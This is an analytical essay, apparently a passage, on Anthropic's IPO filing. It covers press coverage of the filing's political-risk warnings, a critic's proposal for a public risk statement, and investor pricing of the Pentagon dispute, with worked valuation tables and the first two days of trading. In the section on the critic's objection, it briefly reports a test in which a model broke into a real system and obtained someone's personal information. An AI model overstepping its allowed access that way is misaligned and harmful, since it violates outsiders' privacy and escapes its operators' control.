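News reports appear to conflict on whether the filing mentions the president. Axios, as quoted by Political Wire, reported that it "doesn't name the president or his administration specifically", and Stanciuc wrote the same in The Next Web. But according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, Anthropic described how "the president" ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its models.

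Anthropic probably referred to Trump by his office and left out his name. Reuters was paraphrasing when it used the title alone, but its reporters would normally write "President Donald Trump" at first mention, which suggests the wording came from Anthropic. Fortune's story does not contradict this, because Nolan named Trump when explaining the dispute and did not present the name as a quotation.

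Axios and The Next Web said Anthropic didn't name the administration, presumably meaning only that the words "Trump administration" do not appear in the filing. According to The Next Web's summary, the filing does refer to the Pentagon's label, Commerce Department export controls and a White House framework for new models, all of which come from the Trump administration.

Anthropic may also have removed a reference to the president in October. Reuters saw a version at least 24 days older than the public one, and companies often revise a prospectus after comments from the SEC's staff. The public version carries the standard notice that it "is not complete and may be changed". But nobody reported such a change, and the two accounts are consistent without one. Anthropic would also have found it awkward to explain the court case over the February order without saying who gave it.

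Leaving out Trump's name withholds nothing from investors, who all know who was president in February 2026. It also avoids giving him a personal insult to answer on Truth Social in the weeks before the shares were due to go on sale, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's lawyers had this in mind.

### What the headlines added

Anthropic wrote that it could face "political backlash", and Stanciuc's headline quoted that phrase. Political Wire changed "political" to "Trump", writing in its headline that Anthropic "Warns of Trump Backlash". Another outlet's headline about the staff visa warning included the words "Under Trump".

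This is a fair inference about the recent past. Trump gave the February order, his appointees imposed the designation and the export controls, and he had insulted Amodei in September. Curi called the subtext clear, so readers can tell that the connection is an interpretation. The Political Wire headline doesn't indicate this, and a reader could easily assume that Anthropic had named the president in a legal document.

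The change also narrows the warning. "Influential political figures" could include Trump's successor, a committee chair in Congress, a state governor, or people on the left such as Bernie Sanders. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and many people will hold Anthropic's shares for longer than that. An investor who thought the problem was only Trump might expect it to end with his presidency, but Anthropic did not say it would.

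Axios went a little further than the quoted text on another point when it reported that Anthropic "has no plans of changing its behavior". The company had told investors that it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking about AI policy, and a company that plans to keep making political donations has good reason to disclose that in a section about political risk. "Behavior" is broader and sounds more defiant. It might even suggest that Anthropic had ruled out any compromise with the Pentagon, which the quoted text does not establish.

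### Chakravorti's objection

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, criticized the filing on 30 October in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. Chakravorti (2026) argued that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but omits the risks its products pose to everyone else. He proposed that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement".

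The headline also says that the filing "says little about the risks to the rest of us", a stronger claim than the column makes. Chakravorti accepts that the risk factors include catastrophe, job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power. Axios' account of the filing includes at least one case of harm to an outsider, in which a model got into a real system during a test and obtained someone's personal information. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic presents such harms as possible risks to itself. He is right, but the SEC asks for that in a risk section, so his objection is better used to argue for another document than to criticize this one.

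Chakravorti's examples don't help his argument much. They include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm that officials were using before Anthropic existed, a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on AI software that spots growths during colonoscopies, and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content for OpenAI. None of them involves Claude. Chakravorti took the examples from a register of 103 AI risks that he created with Oxfam, and he suggests checking the prospectus against it. The column discloses his role, but he is still recommending his own register.

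He is more persuasive about overreliance, which is when people stop checking what an AI system produces. By his reading, Anthropic mentions this once in passing and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability that can follow. Both could matter to shareholders. If Claude saves a programmer ten hours a week but checking its code properly takes four, the real saving is six hours. A customer who skips the checks will think it is ten, and may pay for Claude on that basis until a serious mistake gets through. If many customers do this, some of Anthropic's revenue depends on them overestimating how much time Claude saves.

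Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to produce something close to what Chakravorti wants. At least every two years, it must report to its stockholders on how it has promoted its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The report must include objective facts about the company's success, so the statute gives some support to his complaint that Anthropic describes "effort rather than results." But the directors choose the standards for measuring success, and the law doesn't require them to make the report public.

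A franker report would also put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and the company says regulators have already treated its openness as a reason for closer scrutiny. If Anthropic alone published a Public Risk Statement, it would give its opponents material while OpenAI and Google kept similar material private. A rule that applied to every large developer would remove that disadvantage, but it would need support from a government that has resisted most AI regulation.

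Investors' risks differ from the public's, especially in the Pentagon dispute. The main question for the public is whether the military will use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that choose their own targets, while shareholders mainly need to know whether Anthropic will lose customers by refusing to allow those uses. If the company had accepted the "any lawful use" term in February, it could have left most of the Pentagon's actions out of its prospectus, but the danger to the public might have been greater.

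## How investors priced the political risk

Anthropic's backers disagreed about the Pentagon dispute from its first week. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six of its investors. J.D. Russell, who runs Alpha Funds, didn't expect the designation to do much harm, because the Pentagon's business was "really just one contract". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected a "net positive" from the public support Anthropic had won. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position, while Russell respected it but was disappointed that the two sides were arguing about national security in public.

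Six people are a small sample of roughly 270 investors, and the largest investors mattered more. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side, according to a Semafor report that Mathews cites. Two investment firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, were contacting other backers to look for a solution, which they were unlikely to do if only one contract was at stake.

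Russell was right that the $200 million contract was small, at about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, but it was no longer a sensible measure of the risk after the Commerce Department's export order in June. Roytburg asked that month whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for a government willing to switch off Anthropic's main product overnight. The cloud analyst David Linthicum answered "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk", and said anyone betting on AI companies should have expected the government to intervene. He thought the fight would hurt Anthropic's own future share price most of all.

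Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published ten days before the export order, suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to pay less for the shares, particularly if an episode like the Pentagon dispute drew attention to it. On this view, the risk comes partly from the government's reaction and partly from the possibility that the company might again choose to give up business on principle.

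Anthropic's valuation kept rising during the conflict, but more slowly than its sales. Investors valued the company at $380 billion shortly before the February ban, about 27 times its annualised revenue. By the funding round in late May, the valuation was $965 billion, or about 21 times annualised revenue, and at the offering price in November it was about 22 times. The lower multiple is consistent with a political discount, but also with the ordinary effect of growth, since a company that has just tripled its sales has less room to do so again.

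### The offering and the first two days

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the initial range of $70 to $78, for a total of $81.3 billion. Investors paid the higher price even though they had had more than three weeks to read the public version of the risk factors. The sale was the largest IPO on record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

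Trading began on 19 November. The table uses prices from Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026) and one early quotation from *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg.

| Time | Price | Compared with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% |
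| Highest price, 19 November | $115.10 | +39% |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | +17% |
| Before the market opened, 20 November | $91.24 | +10% |
| 11:44 a.m., 20 November | about $86 | +4% |

The last of these is a price from the middle of a volatile session and a poor indicator of the share price two weeks later.

The underwriters also used their option to buy another 147 million shares at the offer price, which raised the proceeds to $93.5 billion. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N stock privately, also at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Together, the two sales raised $119.5 billion.

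In February, the worry was that large suppliers might drop Anthropic to protect their business with the Pentagon. Google and Microsoft bought more of the company in the private sale, while one of the two designations was still in force. However, all seven buyers make or sell things Anthropic needs, such as chips and computing capacity, so some of their money will probably come back to them as orders. They might therefore have invested even if they thought the political risk was considerable.

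### What a political risk is worth

A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn over many years, adjusted for delay and risk. A possible setback lowers the price before it happens, roughly in proportion to how likely it is and how much damage it would do.

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose investors would value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion without political risk, but they see a one-in-ten chance that government action would destroy a fifth of that value, or $300 billion. The expected loss is $30 billion, so they should pay 2% less, or about $1.66 less on an $83 share.

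That $30 billion is 150 times the Pentagon contract. Spread over all of Anthropic's shares, $200 million is about one cent each. Losing the Pentagon as a customer could reduce the company's value by more than the contract amount, because investors were paying about 40 times the past year's sales for the company. The contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year, and 40 times that is $4 billion. Even this generous estimate comes to only 22 cents a share, so nearly all of the political risk in the example comes from what the government might do to the rest of the business.

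The answer depends heavily on the two guesses. The table gives the discount from $1.5 trillion for a few others.

| Chance of the event | Loss of 10% | Loss of 20% | Loss of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.5 billion | $15 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 10% | $15 billion | $30 billion | $75 billion |
| 25% | $37.5 billion | $75 billion | $187.5 billion |

A loss of 20% is a severe assumption. A second nineteen-day shutdown might cost $1 billion in sales, which is less than 0.1% of the company's $1.5 trillion value. To reduce that value by $300 billion, the government would have to do lasting damage, for example by issuing orders so often that businesses no longer dared to build on Claude.

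The example also explains why bad political news would affect the shares more than good news. With the discount, the company is worth $1.47 trillion. If the danger disappeared, the value would rise by $30 billion, or 2%. If the government acted, the value would fall to $1.2 trillion, a drop of 18%. Shareholders could therefore go for years without noticing the risk.

Investors may demand a discount of more or less than this 2%, depending on what else they own. Axios expected most institutions to hold shares across the large AI companies. If an export order sent Anthropic's customers to Google, an investor with shares in both would recover some of the loss. An order that frightened investors away from every AI company would lower the price of all these shares at once, so gains elsewhere in the industry would not offset the loss. Investors usually demand a larger discount for the second kind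 of risk.

### Why strong demand doesn't mean investors thought the risk was small

An investor can think a risk is large and still want the shares. A fund manager might think Anthropic would be worth $2.5 trillion if the government left it alone, then subtract a fifth, or $500 billion, for political risk. The manager would still value the company at $2 trillion and would happily buy at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The order book would record that demand but not the discount.

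Anthropic also negotiated the offering price with its banks, which usually leave some room for the shares to rise. A first-day gain of 17% is close to the long-run average for American IPOs, so investors can infer little from it about Anthropic in particular.

In early trading, when opinions differ widely and supply is limited, the price mostly reflects the views of the most optimistic buyers. Someone who thinks a newly listed company is overpriced can decline to buy, but betting against it means borrowing shares, which is often difficult or expensive in the first days. Few existing holders could sell, either. Employees, for instance, could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). CBS News quoted one explanation for the volatility: "wildly different opinions" about how profitable Anthropic would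 be.

Many buyers of Anthropic's shares were probably not thinking about the D.C. Circuit case. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). On the first day, individual investors bought about $772 million more in the market, the most that Vanda Research has recorded for a debut (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded the supply. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027, so people who wanted shares in a leading AI developer had few choices.

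### What analysts said

The analysts who set price targets for Anthropic's shares have not published a separate figure for the political risk. Needham, a broker that had no part in the offering, rated Anthropic a buy with a target of $150. The average target across five buy ratings was about $116, Dina reports from Bloomberg's data. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global began covering the company without a rating or a target. A 2% political discount would change Needham's target by $3, less than a tenth of the gap between that target and the average. An analyst could therefore have included such a discount without readers being able to detect it from the target.

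After the debut, analysts voiced worries about price. Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook told Reuters that at this valuation "the growth plan is largely priced in." Tejal Patel, who runs the shareholder group SOC Investment Group, said that a fall after a prominent listing was normal but that nobody knew how volatile this one would be. Neither comment was about politics, but if buyers have already paid for years of fast growth, as Rolfes suggested, anything that interrupts that growth, including an export order, can lower the price more.

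The explicit opinions on political risk come mainly from people who did not set price targets, such as Linthicum in June and Weiss Ratings, which said Wall Street had missed the danger of a shutdown. Weiss may be right, but that is hard to show because nobody can see how much investors deducted for the risk.

### The fall on 20 November

Anthropic's shares fell sharply on their second day of trading. Reuters reported that they were down 6% early in the morning. They were down more than 10% by 7:25 a.m. in New York, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads*, reported a 14% fall shortly before the market opened, and by 11:44 the fall was about 11%.

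Around the same day, the Pentagon's Emil Michael reportedly defended the designation on CNBC and cited the appeals court's ruling. There are good reasons not to link the fall to the interview.

*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) had already reported Michael's position in September, and the ruling was eight weeks old. Everyone who bought at $83 could have known both facts. A restatement should move the price only if it changes what investors expect, for instance by ruling out a settlement they had been counting on.

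The 11% fall was also far too big for the interview to explain. In the worked example, an interview that raised the chance of serious government action from 10% to 12% would lower the share price by about 0.4%. For politics to explain the whole fall, investors would have had to raise that chance from 10% to about 64% in one morning. An export order might cause a jump that large, but a familiar official repeating a known view almost certainly would not.

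Many other factors could also explain the fall. Global shares were heading for their longest losing streak in more than three years, and investors had worried about Nvidia for weeks after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was forced out. Bloomberg also pointed to Apple's plans for its own AI agent. SoftBank, a Japanese group with a large stake in OpenAI and no dispute with the Pentagon, fell 14.5% in Tokyo that day. Nolan attributed Anthropic's fall to general weakness in technology shares and did not mention the designation.

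One of the reported causes was political, but it had little to do with Trump or the Pentagon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms, and Bloomberg reported that this could make new data centres harder to approve. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already written to Amodei in October to warn that the offering could bring volatility and risk into the financial system (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

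American share indexes moved much less than Anthropic's shares. Futures on the Nasdaq 100, which is dominated by technology companies, were down 1.8% before the market opened. A ticker on Moadel's page shows the index down 0.55% and the broader S&P 500 up 0.24%, but gives no time. Even if Anthropic normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq 100, the index's 0.55% fall would account for only about one of the 11 percentage points. CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, is a closer comparison, and it was down 6% when Anthropic was down 14%. The other 8 points were particular to Anthropic and could have come from Apple's plans, early buyers taking profits, or the shares' high starting price.

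### What an event study would need

Economists have a standard method for this problem, called an event study. They first measure how a share normally moves with the market, using perhaps 100 to 250 trading days before the news. From that they work out what the share should have done on the day, and subtract it from what it did:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. The economist then checks whether the abnormal return is large compared with the share's usual unexplained movements.

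On 20 November Anthropic had completed only one day of trading, so nobody could estimate α, β or how much its shares usually move. It will not have 100 trading days of data until about mid-April 2027. Until then a researcher could use estimates from similar companies, but few are much like Anthropic.

The method also requires surprising news that arrives at a known minute and does not coincide with other important news. Michael's interview was not a surprise, and it coincided with a global sell-off. The shares were already down more than 10% by 7:25 a.m., so if Michael spoke after that, he can't have caused the early fall.

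Even with a long trading history, small changes in political risk would be hard to detect. If Anthropic's shares typically move 4% a day for unrelated reasons, which would be unsurprising after such a start, neither a 0.4% reaction to an interview nor the 2% gain from removing the risk altogether could be distinguished from normal movement. An 18% fall after a damaging new order would be obvious without statistical analysis.

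The events that contributed most to the risk, in February and June, came before Anthropic's shares were listed, so a researcher could look instead at the shares of Amazon, which owned nearly 15% of Anthropic at the time of the listing. At the November valuation, an 18% fall in Anthropic would reduce the value of that stake by about $40 billion. But Amazon is a huge company whose shares move for many other reasons, and in June they might also have moved because Amazon was reportedly the source of the complaint about Fable 5.

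The D.C. Circuit's decision on whether to rehear the designation case would be a better test, because the court will publish it at a definite time and investors don't know the answer in advance. A small reaction could still mean either that investors had expected the result or that they didn't think the designation mattered much. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know the odds investors had given the petition, perhaps from a prediction market.
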